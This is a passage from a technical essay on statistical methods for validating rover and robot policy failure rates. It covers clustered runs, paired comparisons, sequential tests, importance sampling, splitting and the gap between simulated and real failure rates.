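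Launch-vehicle engineers at NASA work with the same trade-off. Hanson and Beard, in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, call the chance of accepting a bad design *consumer risk* and the chance of rejecting a good one *producer risk*. NASA requirements typically limit consumer risk to 10%, which is equivalent to 90% confidence. At that level, these test plans verify a failure probability below 0.135%, the share of a normal distribution that lies more than three standard deviations above the mean:

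| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Failure rate at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,705 | 0% |
| 1 | 2,880 | 0.035% |
| 2 | 3,941 | 0.051% |
| 10 | 11,410 | 0.088% |

Even with ten failures allowed, the observed rate must stay well below 0.135%. A common mistake is to accept a design because its observed rate just meets the requirement. In Hanson and Beard's example, 5 failures in 2,000 runs give an observed rate of 0.25%, but the 90% upper limit is 0.463%, so the result is weak evidence that the true probability is below 0.25%.

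A team can also set in advance the risks of accepting a bad policy and rejecting a good one. Hanson and Beard's plan takes 7,579 runs and allows 13 failures. It accepts at most 10% of designs that fail with probability 0.25% and rejects at most 10% of those that fail with probability 0.125%. This is a fairer test than a zero-failure rule because the team specifies how good a policy must be to have a reasonable chance of passing. The 90% standard is looser than the 95% used above, and for a rover policy with a 1% failure limit it requires 230 runs without a failure instead of 299.

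The same arithmetic gives limits for measured quantities. If the steepest tilt in 299 runs is 18 degrees, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of all runs would exceed 18 degrees. This is because the probability that all 299 runs stay below the true 99th percentile is only 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. The tester doesn't need to assume anything about the shape of the tilt distribution. Hanson and Beard use this method for structural loads and accelerations, and warn that the 99.865th percentile a spreadsheet calculates from 2,000 runs will usually be too low.

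### Runs that share a map

All of these formulas assume independent runs, which the 20 runs that Chow and colleagues made on each of their 20 maps were not.

Let r be the correlation between the failure indicators of two runs on the same map. With m runs per map, the sum over one map has m variance terms of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariance terms of r · p(1 − p). Its variance is therefore larger by a factor of

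1 + (m − 1)r

than it would be for independent runs, and so is the variance of the failure rate. With 20 runs per map the factor is 1 + 19r. At r = 0.5 it is 10.5, and the 400 runs are worth 400/10.5, or about 38 independent ones.

The correlation depends on how much the maps differ. If a run on a given map fails with probability q, which varies from map to map, then

r = Var(q) / [ p(1 − p) ]

The value of r is 0 when every map has the same q, and 1 when each map either always or never causes a failure. In the second case, the 400 runs give only as much information as 20 independent runs. The frozen risk-neutral policy probably had an r close to 1, because its failures seem to have come mostly from blocked routes. For example, if a third of maps are blocked and runs on them fail 96% of the time, while runs on the other maps fail 2% of the time, r is about 0.88.

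The risk-neutral policy failed in 121 of 400 runs, for which the formula that assumes independence gives an interval of 26% to 35%. The interval widens to roughly 16% to 45% at r = 0.5 and 10% to 50% at r = 1. Chow and colleagues' comparison still holds, because the two policies' failure rates differ by 29 percentage points, which is about 3.8 standard errors at r = 0.5 and about 2.7 at r = 1, the worst case.

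#### More maps or more runs per map

With M maps and m runs on each, the variance splits into two parts:

variance of the failure rate = p(1 − p) · [ r/M + (1 − r)/(Mm) ]

More runs per map reduce only the term that contains m. With 20 maps and r = 0.5, a million runs per map would give as much information as 40 independent runs, hardly more than the 38 that Chow and colleagues got from 20 runs per map. For a fixed total number of runs, using a new map for every run is never worse than dividing the runs among maps in any other way.

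On a grid, a new random map costs almost nothing, so one run per map is the obvious choice. A detailed 3D scene may take far longer to build than to drive through. In that case, the most efficient number of runs per map is

m = √( (cost of a map / cost of a run) · (1 − r)/r )

If a map takes as much compute as 100 runs and r = 0.5, this gives 10 runs per map. At r = 0.05, where maps matter less, it gives about 44.

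Extra runs per map also help show how much the maps differ, which matters to a team that will drive the same ground repeatedly. Hanson and Beard face a similar problem with rockets, because an assembled vehicle may be heavy and slow or light and fast, and it stays that way for its flight. They simulate each type separately and vary only what remains unknown on launch day, since a success rate for all vehicles together may be much too optimistic for the slow one.

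#### Resampling by map

When a tester does not know r, the *bootstrap* can estimate the uncertainty from the data. It treats the observed results as a stand-in for the full distribution:

1. Draw 20 maps at random from the 20 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each map drawn, and compute the failure rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
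4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

The program must resample whole maps. Suppose six maps had 20 failures each, one had a single failure and 13 had none, for a total of 121 failures. Resampling by map gives a range of about 10% to 50% for the failure rate. Resampling individual runs would break up the clusters and give the misleading 26% to 35% again.

With only 20 maps, the bootstrap range tends to be somewhat too narrow. It is useless when no run fails, since every resample then has a failure rate of zero. A cautious tester can then count maps instead of runs. With 95% confidence, 400 independent runs without a failure would show that p is at most 0.75%, but 20 maps without a failure show only that the share of maps with failures is at most 14%.

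### Comparing two policies on the same maps

A comparison has two sources of error, because both failure rates are estimates. If the policies run on separate random maps, one may simply draw easier maps than the other. *Common random numbers* remove much of this luck by giving every policy the same maps and the same disturbances. The variance of the difference between the two failure rates f_A and f_B is

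Var(f_A − f_B) = Var(f_A) + Var(f_B) − 2 · Cov(f_A, f_B)

When both policies are run on the same maps, the covariance between their outcomes is usually positive, because a map that is hard for one policy tends to be hard for the other. This makes the estimated difference between their failure rates more precise without extra runs.

Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2023), in *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions*, simulated a solar-powered rover that has to reach sunlight before its battery runs low. Faults occur at random, on average once every 5 kilometres, and each one stops the rover for ten hours. To compare four driving speeds, each with its own policy, Lamarre and colleagues generated 100,000 fault profiles and reused them for every start state. In one profile, three early faults made the slowest rover narrowly miss a period of sunlight and fail,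 while the other three rovers reached safety. Because all four faced the same faults, the difference in outcome came from their speeds and policies rather than from luck.

Comparing two policies on the same random numbers works only if the numbers stay aligned. Lamarre and colleagues placed faults by distance driven, so a slow and a fast rover meet a fault after the same number of metres. On a grid, the program should draw the map and the slips from separate random streams and assign each slip to a time step. Otherwise, one extra move by one policy shifts every later random number, and the two runs soon share only the map.

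In this study, sharing profiles probably helped more to explain failures than to detect differences. At one departure time, the rovers with speeds of 0.05 and 0.10 metres per second failed in 3.3% and 4.3% of runs. With 100,000 runs each, that gap is about 12 standard errors even without shared profiles. Sharing is much more useful for detecting differences when a test has only a few hundred runs.

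#### McNemar's test

When both policies are run on the same maps, each map has one of four results: both policies succeed, both fail, only A fails, or only B fails. Maps on which both succeed or both fail don't show which policy is safer. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only b, the number of maps on which only A fails, and c, the number on which only B fails. If the policies are equally safe, each of these b + c maps is equally likely to be one on which A fails or one on which B fails.

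Suppose A fails on 12 of 200 maps and B fails on 4, all of which A also fails on. Then A alone fails on 8 maps (b = 8) and B alone fails on none (c = 0). If the policies were equally safe, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be the probability that eight fair coins all land the same way, which is 2/2⁸, or 0.008. This probability is called the *p-value*. A test that ignores the pairing and compares 12 in 200 with 4 in 200 gives a p-value of about 0.07, which most researchers would consider inconclusive.

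McNemar's test needs independent pairs. If several runs share a map, the tester should resample by map here as well, keeping both policies' results together.

#### How many runs a comparison needs

Let the true failure probabilities be p_A and p_B. To detect the difference with a probability (or *power*) of 80%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level and separate maps, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_A − p_B)²

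The 0.84 is the number of standard errors that gives 80% power. To distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 2%, n is about 590 runs per policy. To distinguish 1% from 0.5%, it is about 4,700. A difference as large as the one in 2015, 30% against 1.25%, would need only about 21 independent runs per policy.

Testing both policies on the same maps can reduce these numbers considerably. If the 2% policy fails only on maps where the 5% policy also fails, about 260 shared maps are enough, instead of 590 per policy. If the failures are unrelated, sharing maps reduces the number needed by almost nothing.

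### The rover counts again

Over the three grids of the 2020 experiment, the expected-cost policy failed 48 times in 300 runs, the CVaR policy 9 times and the EVaR policy twice. Ahmadi and colleagues don't report testing the policies on the same maps, so the runs have to be treated as unpaired.

Expected cost is clearly less safe than CVaR. If the two were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 48 to 9 would occur less than once in a million experiments.

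The comparison between CVaR and EVaR is much closer. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that 11 failures, scattered at random over 600 runs, would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 2. The chance of 2 or fewer on the EVaR side is 3.15%, and including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it to a p-value of 0.063. A test with the normal approximation gives 0.033 for the same counts. These results fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold, so the data do not settle whether the failure rates differ.

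The same team's longer 2021 paper reports more failures. In a total of 600 runs per policy across six settings, CVaR failed 108 times and EVaR 58 times at level 0.7, compared with 63 and 29 times at level 0.2. The differences between CVaR and EVaR are 4.2 standard errors at level 0.7 and 3.7 at level 0.2, so chance is a poor explanation if the runs were independent.

They may not have been, because the paper doesn't give the number of maps. A more cautious calculation counts each setting as a single observation. EVaR had fewer failures than CVaR in all six settings at both levels. If each method were equally likely to have fewer failures in any setting, the same method would have fewer in all six with probability 2/64, or about 0.03. This evidence is weaker but still favours EVaR. The result applies only to those grids and penalties, and it doesn't resolve the earlier doubt about whether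 the cautious rovers reached their destination.

### The best of many policies

Designers usually test several policies, with different risk levels, penalties and planners, and keep the one with the fewest failures. The measured failure rate of that policy is then lower on average than its true rate, because the selection favours policies that failed less often in the test by chance.

Suppose 20 policies all fail with probability 5%, and each gets 100 independent runs. One policy has at most 1 failure with probability

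0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 · 0.05 · 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.037

The chance that at least one of the 20 does so well is 1 − (1 − 0.037)²⁰, or 53%. The best of the 20 has about 1.4 failures on average, so its reported failure rate would typically be 1 or 2% when the true rate is 5%.

Zero-failure tests have the same problem. A policy with a 1% failure probability has just under a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. If 20 such policies are tested, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

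One remedy is to test all 20 policies more strictly. Dividing the 5% error by 20 gives 0.25% per policy, and ln(0.0025)/ln(0.99) gives 597 clean runs for each, or 11,940 in total. Choosing the winner with a modest number of runs and then testing it on 299 fresh ones, with new maps and new random numbers, usually takes less computation. The final count must exclude the selection runs, because luck in those runs may have helped the winner get chosen.

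Each revision counts as an additional policy. A designer who looks at the failures, adjusts the penalty and reruns the same 100 maps until the count is low has selected a policy that suits those maps, even if only one version was in use at a time. The policy frozen at the start of the test must therefore be the last version, and the final count must use maps that played no part in the adjustments.

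### Stopping early and adding runs

Stopping as soon as the result looks good, or adding runs when it does not, changes the error rate of the test. In an extreme case, a tester restarts the count after every failure and continues until 299 runs in a row succeed. A policy that fails 1% of the time will then always pass eventually, after about 1,900 runs on average.

Milder versions also do harm. Suppose the plan is 299 runs with no failures, and a tester who sees one failure extends the test to 473 runs, where one failure is acceptable. Each of these tests has an error rate of 5% on its own. Used together, they accept a policy with a failure probability of 1% in

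0.99²⁹⁹ + (299 · 0.01 · 0.99²⁹⁸) · 0.99¹⁷⁴ = 0.050 + 0.026 = 7.6%

of cases. The added term is the chance of exactly one failure in the first 299 runs and none in the next 174.

A zero-failure test can stop at the first failure, because the policy has already failed it. Rejecting a bad policy therefore usually takes few runs. A policy with a failure probability of 5% takes about 20 runs on average. But the tester shouldn't report one failure divided by the number of runs so far as the failure rate. For this policy, that figure would average about 16%, because early failures produce very high rates.

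*Sequential tests* let researchers check the results repeatedly by accounting for those checks in the error calculation from the start. They matter most when runs are expensive, as with real robots. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that robot researchers often have only 10 to 60 trials per setting. They simulated pairs of equally good policies and, after every trial, applied Barnard's test, a standard test for a fixed number of trials. The rate of false conclusions exceeded the intended 5%.

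In the STEP method, the tester must set the error limit and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, a precomputed rule uses the two success counts to give one of three decisions: the new policy is better, it is worse, or testing continues. A program builds the rule by spreading the permitted error evenly over the possible stopping points. With a 5% limit and at most 500 trials, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points to the error allowed so far. At each point, the program makes the set of counts that end the test as large as possible while keeping the total chance of a false conclusion within that allowance. It checks this for equally good policies at many closely spaced values of their shared success rate.

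STEP saved many trials when the policies differed greatly. One policy folded a towel in 92% of 50 trials and an earlier version in 56%, and STEP needed 19 to 23 trials per policy to distinguish them, depending on the maximum set in advance. In a simulated cube-stacking task with success rates of 3% and 0%, STEP stopped after 225 trials per policy, while two older sequential methods took 329 and 417. No method reached a decision for two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, because detecting a true difference of that size takes about 490 runs per policy by the sample-size formula.

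The towel trials also show clustering on real hardware. STEP assumes that each trial starts from a fresh random situation, but Snyder and colleagues repeated each of five starting arrangements ten times. Their conclusion holds for those five arrangements but is less certain for others.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential comparison to partial scores, such as the fraction of a task completed. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running number X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores r₁ for the new policy and r₀ for the baseline, both between 0 and 1, the program updates it:

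new X = X · [ 1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀) ]

The stake ξ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier trials. X behaves like the bankroll of a gambler who bets that the new policy is better. If the policy isn't better, the bets are fair at best, and the probability that X ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20, while keeping the false positive rate at or below 5%.

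The rule also works for failures if a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. At a constant stake of 0.5, each map on which only the baseline fails multiplies X by 1.5, and each map on which only the new policy fails halves X. If only the baseline fails on eight maps in a row, X reaches 25.6 and the test ends. A one-sided McNemar's test would need only five such maps, but it allows the data to be tested only once.

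On data from more than 4,500 trials with real robots and 2,000 in simulation, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests of success or failure. The savings over success-or-failure tests come partly from comparing mean progress instead. This can show that one policy gets further on average, but a rover that covers 95% of the route and then crashes scores almost as well as one that arrives.

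## Measuring failures too rare to count directly

Estimating a failure probability p with a 10% relative error by plain counting requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p runs. That is 100,000 runs if p is one in a thousand, and ten billion if p is one in 100 million. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should not deploy a car that causes more than one accident per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, showing that a car's accident rate is below that limit takes about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident.

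Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but testing may still require too many of them. The slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) estimate that validating airplane-level safety would take five years with 16 simulations running in parallel.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* means simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for it. Let x stand for all the random events of one run, such as the rock positions and the slips. P(x) is their true probability, and I(x) is the failure indicator. The tester draws x from another distribution Q, the *proposal distribution*. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

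p = Σ I(x) · P(x) = Σ I(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · Q(x)

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from Q in which each failure counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. With n runs, the estimate is

estimate of p = (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ) / n, with weights wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

It is right on average for any Q that gives some probability to every x that can occur and cause a failure.

Suppose the rover's route runs through a gap between two rocks, A and B, and the rover crashes if and only if both have shifted into the gap. Each rock shifts into it independently with probability 0.02, so the probability of a crash is p = 0.02² = 0.0004. Plain counting needs about 250,000 runs to estimate p with a 10% relative error.

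If the program now shifts each rock into the gap with probability 0.5, both shift in a quarter of the runs, and each failure has weight (0.02/0.5) · (0.02/0.5) = 0.0016. If 100 of 400 runs fail, the estimate is 100 × 0.0016/400 = 0.0004. About 300 runs are enough for a 10% relative error.

If the program moved both rocks into the gap every time, every run would fail with a weight of 0.0004, and a single run would give the exact answer. This is the ideal proposal distribution, which contains only failures, in proportion to their true probabilities:

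Q*(x) = I(x) · P(x) / p

To construct it, the tester would have to know which conditions cause failure and also p, the number the test is supposed to find.

A tester can often approximate the ideal distribution for a planned policy. Let u(s) be the chance of failing from state s. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that a program samples from the ideal distribution if it multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by u(s′)/u(s). On a small grid with a known map, the repeated averaging described at the start gives u exactly. For a detailed simulator, a tester can estimate u on a coarse grid and use the estimate to steer the detailed runs. The weights then correct for the coarse grid's errors, provided the estimate isn't zero anywhere that a failure is possible.

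*Policy Validation* applies a similar idea to the start of each aircraft encounter. It uses a coarse version of the problem to compute the collision probability for each combination of altitude and climb rate 20 seconds before the aircraft meet. It then starts more simulations from the dangerous combinations. This produced 939 collisions, while direct sampling produced 246. The weighted estimate came close to the true value within 10,000 runs, and the estimates from the two methods agreed by 50,000 runs.

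The number of collisions is a poor measure of the gain, because collisions can have very different weights. Suppose that 10% of start states lead to a collision with probability 4% and the rest with probability 0.1%, so that p = 0.49%. Choosing start states in proportion to their collision probability, as the chapter does, gives nearly seven times as many collisions as direct sampling, but the theoretical standard error is no smaller. A collision from one of the safer states has 40 times the weight of one from the riskier states. A sample of 1,000 runs has an 83% chance of containing no collisions from the safer states, and the estimate is then typically around 0.4%, compared with the true 0.49%.

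Uesato and colleagues proved that, when the outcome still depends on chance after the start state is chosen, the best proposal distribution weights each start state by the square root of its failure probability. In this example, this weighting halves the number of runs needed for a given standard error.

### Estimates that look precise and are too low

If a third rock, C, lies elsewhere on the route through the gap and blocks the path on its own with probability 0.001, the true failure probability rises to 0.0014. A tester who overlooks C raises the shift probability only for A and B.

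In 300 runs, there is a 74% chance that C never moves onto the path. The estimate is then about 0.0004, with a calculated relative error of about 10%, but the true probability is 3.5 times as high. Nothing in the output looks suspicious, since about 75 runs failed and those runs all have the same small weight.

If C does block the path in one run, and A and B happen to stay in place, that failure has a weight of (0.98/0.5)² = 3.84, which is 2,400 times the weight of each failure in the gap. It lifts the estimate to about 0.013, nine times too high. This error is easy to notice. The estimate jumps after a single run, and the standard error is almost as large as the estimate. The *effective sample size* of the failures, which is the number of equally weighted failures that would be as informative, also collapses:

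effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In this example, the effective sample size is about 1, although 76 runs failed. The survey lists large weights and a small effective sample size as signs of a poor proposal distribution. Small, equal weights don't prove that the distribution is good, because a type of failure that never occurs in the test doesn't affect them.

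The tester can guard against this by making some plain runs as well. In this example, 3,000 plain runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure caused by C. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both methods side by side and using the plain count if it contains at least several failures, which at worst doubles the computation. Once the tester knows about C, raising its shift probability to 0.5 as well gives a 10% relative error in about 340 runs.

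Raising the probability for every rock on the map would avoid such oversights, but each run's weight would then include a factor for every rock. If the true shift probability is 0.2 and the test uses 0.5, each rock multiplies the mean squared weight by 0.2²/0.5 + 0.8²/0.5 = 1.36. The mean squared weight is about 2.5 with three rocks. With 80 rocks, as in the test by Chow and colleagues, it is about 5 × 10¹⁰, and a few runs would determine almost the whole estimate.

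In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) simulate robots that follow a fixed path under random disturbances, and they aim each run at one obstacle. For each nearby obstacle point, a proposal distribution applies the most likely shift in the disturbances that brings the robot, on average, to that point. The program picks one of these distributions for each run, according to a rough estimate of the chance of a collision at each point.

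They also used the rough estimate as a *control variate*. Its true mean is easy to compute, so the program can calculate how far the sample average differs from it by chance and subtract the corresponding error from the collision estimate. The correlation between the two was about 0.8, which would remove 0.8² = 64% of the variance in plain sampling.

The program needed only a few thousand simulated trips to solve a complete planning problem, adjusting a path several times until its collision probability was about 1%. Plain counting takes about 38,000 trips to estimate a 1% collision probability for a single path to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the method relies on linear equations of motion and normally distributed noise, and Janson and colleagues note that there is no general recipe for choosing the sampling distribution Q.

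The *cross-entropy method* can search for dangers when nobody knows where they are. It runs a batch of simulations, keeps the most dangerous 1 to 20% (for example, those that passed closest to an obstacle), and fits the proposal distribution to them. It repeats these steps until the most dangerous runs are failures. If the proposal distribution has a single peak, it may concentrate on the gap between A and B and rarely produce runs near C.

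In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) estimate failure rates for simulators that take a lot of computation to run. They repeatedly fit a faster statistical model to the results so far and use it to predict failures. This model can also miss a danger that hasn't come up in any of the simulations.

### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

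*Splitting*, also called subset simulation, needs a score that gets worse as a run approaches failure, such as the rover's smallest distance from a rock. It writes the failure probability as a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(within 4 m) · P(within 2 m, given within 4 m) · P(within 1 m, given within 2 m) · P(contact, given within 1 m)

If each factor is 0.1, then p = 0.0001. No single factor is rare, so each is easy to estimate by counting. The program can choose the levels as it goes:

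1. Simulate 3,600 runs and find the distance that separates the closest tenth from the rest. This is the first level.
2. Discard the other runs and copy the survivors until there are 3,600 again.
3. Make small random changes to the events in each copy. Accept them by a rule that preserves the true probabilities, and reject any change that takes the run back above the level.
4. Set the next level in the same way and repeat until the level is contact. Multiply the fractions.

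If the runs at every level were independent, the relative error would be √(4 × 0.9/(0.1 × 3,600)) = 10%. Plain counting needs a million runs to reach the same error. Each change in step 3 needs a new simulation, so with ten changes per copy, the total is about 112,000 runs. The copies also stay somewhat alike, which makes the true error larger than 10%. The advantage over plain counting grows as failures become rarer, because a failure ten times as rare adds only one more level.

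Splitting can also miss a type of failure. Suppose some collisions happen because the steering locks on a stretch with plenty of clearance. Shortly before such a collision, the run looks safer than most, and a small change in the timing of the fault may leave the rover far from any rock. If the first batch contains no such collision, the program keeps only the runs that pass close to rocks in the ordinary way. A tester can look for this problem by repeating the whole procedure with new random numbers. The warning signs are estimates that differ widely and final failures that all descend from one or two of the original runs. But if every repetition misses the steering fault, the estimates will agree and be too low.

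Step 1 needs scores to rank, so the method cannot work from a record of only success or failure. Uesato and colleagues give this as their reason for not comparing their method with splitting or the cross-entropy method. One of their two tests might have allowed a comparison, because it counted a simulated humanoid as fallen when its head dropped below a fixed height, and head height is a natural score.

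### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of learned agent. One drives a simulated car and fails if it hits a wall, and the other keeps a humanoid body standing and fails if it falls. After 300,000 training runs, the humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, so plain testing would need more runs than training did to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

Their solution uses data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed much more often and whose failures were already recorded during training. A neural network trained on these records predicts the failure probability for each starting condition, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose. To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate p, it uses the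 predictions to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling.

| Runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate p within a factor of 3, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate p within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% confidence. For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the number of runs needed to find a failure by a factor of roughly 3,100, but reduced the number needed to estimate the failure probability by a factor of only 34. The estimate gained less because it has to cover all types of failure in the right proportions, while a search can stop at the first failure of any type. Including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor, finding a humanoid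 failure was only 61 times faster than with plain sampling.

The team also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. With plain sampling, 36 of them did not fail during the evaluation, so there was no way to rank those 36. The version chosen using importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using plain sampling.

These results are from 2018, cover two tasks, and depend on old and new versions failing in related ways. If training removes one weakness and creates another, the predictor will underrate the new weakness, and with few runs the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against 5 million plain driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs, but such a check would be impractical in most cases where the method is needed.

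A policy computed from a model has no training history. The closest substitute might be a set of policies planned with smaller collision penalties, which would crash more often and perhaps in similar places. For example, the crashes of a risk-neutral rover policy could show which rocks to move when testing a risk-averse one.

### Searching for a failure

To find failures rather than measure their rate, a program can act as an adversary that chooses the disturbances. *Adaptive stress testing* rewards the program at each step with the log probability of the disturbance it chose, and gives a large penalty to a run that ends without a failure. The log probabilities add up to the log probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so the most likely failing run gets the highest score. *Policy Validation* suggests tying the penalty to the miss distance, so that a near miss is penalized less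 than a run that was never in danger.

Searching for the most likely failure does not give a failure rate, and fixing the failure it finds may barely lower that rate. Suppose one rock blocks the rover's path with probability 1%, and forty others do so with probability 0.1% each. The search finds the first rock, and repairing the route there lowers the probability of the most likely failure from 1% to 0.1%. The total failure probability falls only from 4.9% to 3.9%.

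For the same reason, finding that a policy's most likely failure is extremely implausible is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Policy Validation* advises that designers can be more confident in a policy after such a finding, which is reasonable when few different runs lead to failure. But a long run involves so many random events that any particular run, successful or not, is very improbable, and millions of improbable failing runs can add up to a considerable risk.

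In *Fast discovery of influential outcomes for risk-aware MPDM*, Mehta, Ferrer and Olson used search inside the planner of a robot that moves among pedestrians and repeatedly chooses whether to go ahead, follow someone or stop. For each option, the program nudges the simulated pedestrians toward a collision to find situations that are both likely and costly. With 50 simulations, the search performed about as well as random sampling with 500. They point out that the situations found this way are not a random sample, so their average cost does not estimate the expected cost. They therefore changed the decision rule so that the robot chooses the option whose highest value of probability times cost is lowest.

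Search and estimation also work well together. In the example with three rocks, once a search finds C, the tester can raise C's shift probability and use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. Mehta and colleagues mention this combination but do not test it.

### Bounds from geometry

Some collision probabilities can be calculated or bounded without simulated runs. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification and the estimation of failure probabilities as sampling methods, and separately covers formal methods, which reason about the states a system can reach.

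Suppose the map shows the edge of a rock 1.2 metres from the rover's track, and the map error in that direction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The rock reaches the track only if the error exceeds four standard deviations, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Estimating this probability within 10% by counting failures directly would take about three million runs.

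Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, extend the calculation to whole scenes. Around each uncertain obstacle they construct a *shadow*, a region that contains the entire obstacle with probability at least 1 − ε. A smaller ε gives a larger shadow. For each obstacle, the program finds the smallest ε whose shadow still misses all the space the robot will pass through. If no shadow touches that space, then

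collision probability ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

The program finds each ε by repeated halving, so the computation it needs grows with log(1/ε), while the computation for plain counting grows with 1/ε. In one example, Axelrod and colleagues certified a path with a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ after six collision checks per obstacle. Estimating a probability of that size within 10% by plain counting would take 4.5 million runs. Giving every obstacle the same ε failed to certify this path, because a distant obstacle then used up as much of the permitted risk as a close one.

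The sum over obstacles is a valid upper bound even if their errors are correlated, and it is nearly exact when the errors are independent and collisions are rare. Summing risks along the path is much less accurate. Janson and colleagues tested a common approximation that sums the collision probabilities at about 100 points on a path. For a path with a true collision probability of about 1%, the sum was 23%. A robot that drifts into an obstacle is usually in collision at several neighbouring points, and the sum counts each of them. The sum grows without limit as points are added. A planner that relies on it will take needless detours or find no acceptable path.

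The shadow method needs flat-sided obstacles whose faces have normally distributed errors with known means and covariances. It also requires advance knowledge of all the space the robot may enter. For a rover that can slip at any step, that space may eventually include most of the map, and the bound becomes useless unless the slips are limited.

When a robot replans, a valid bound on its total collision probability has to include the risk it has already taken. Axelrod and colleagues describe a robot that always follows a path with at most a 30% chance of collision. After safely passing the first obstacle, it switches to a shorter path that again carries a 30% risk. Each plan meets the limit, but the total collision probability is 1 − 0.7² = 51%.

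Very small bounds also depend on the far tail of the assumed error distribution. If the standard deviation of the map error is 0.4 metres instead of 0.3, the rock 1.2 metres from the track is three standard deviations away rather than four, and the collision probability is 0.135%, about 43 times as high. Importance sampling with the same wrong standard deviation would give the same underestimate, however many runs the tester made.

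## Whether simulated failure rates predict real ones

A simulated failure rate measures how often a policy fails in the simulator, and it can differ from the rate on real missions for two reasons. Let f be the failure rate in n simulated runs, p_sim the failure probability in the simulator and p_real the failure probability in reality. Then

f − p_real = (f − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real)

The first bracket is the *sampling error*, which shrinks as the number of runs n grows. The second is the *model error*, which does not depend on n.

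Suppose a rover policy fails in 1% of missions in the simulator and 3% of real ones. After 25 simulated runs, the standard error is about two percentage points, already as small as the gap between the simulated and real rates. After 10,000 runs, the 95% interval is typically 0.8% to 1.2%, far below the real rate.

The gap can be much larger if the simulator lacks a hazard. Suppose it includes rocks and wheel slip but no soft sand, and sand traps the rover on 1 in 500 real missions. After a million simulated runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability in the simulator is below 3 in a million, but the real one is at least 2,000 in a million. Another billion runs would lower the simulator's limit further but would not close the gap, because none of them would include sand.

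A short real test probably wouldn't reveal the sand problem either. In 100 real missions, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%, and a 95% chance requires about 1,500 missions. So someone has to think of sand and add it to the simulator, where it is easy to test.

### A simple model for planning, a detailed one for testing

Testing a plan in the same model used to make it leaves out any factors missing from that model. John, Mohammadi Kashani and colleagues make this point about underwater robots in *Reliable Plan Selection with Quantified Risk-Sensitivity*. The robots' planning models omit unpredictable currents, noisy acoustic sensors and the difficulty of locating a robot without satellite navigation. They propose generating several plans in a simple model and assessing each one in an underwater physics simulator.

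They do not choose among the plans by mean reward alone, because the plan with the highest mean can fail more often than another plan, as route A did in the two-route example.

In *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots*, Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues (2024) tried the method on a simulated inspection of storage tanks. The planner works with a few critical waypoints and the risk of collision near them. They obtained five plans by varying a parameter that sets how cautious the planner is. Another program turned each plan into a detailed path, and the physics simulator ran each path ten times, with one tank's position slightly altered.

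The shortest plan covered 25 metres and took 293 seconds on average. Another covered 34 metres but took only one second longer, presumably because the robot has to slow down near the tanks. The simple model could not have shown this, because it scores plans by their length.

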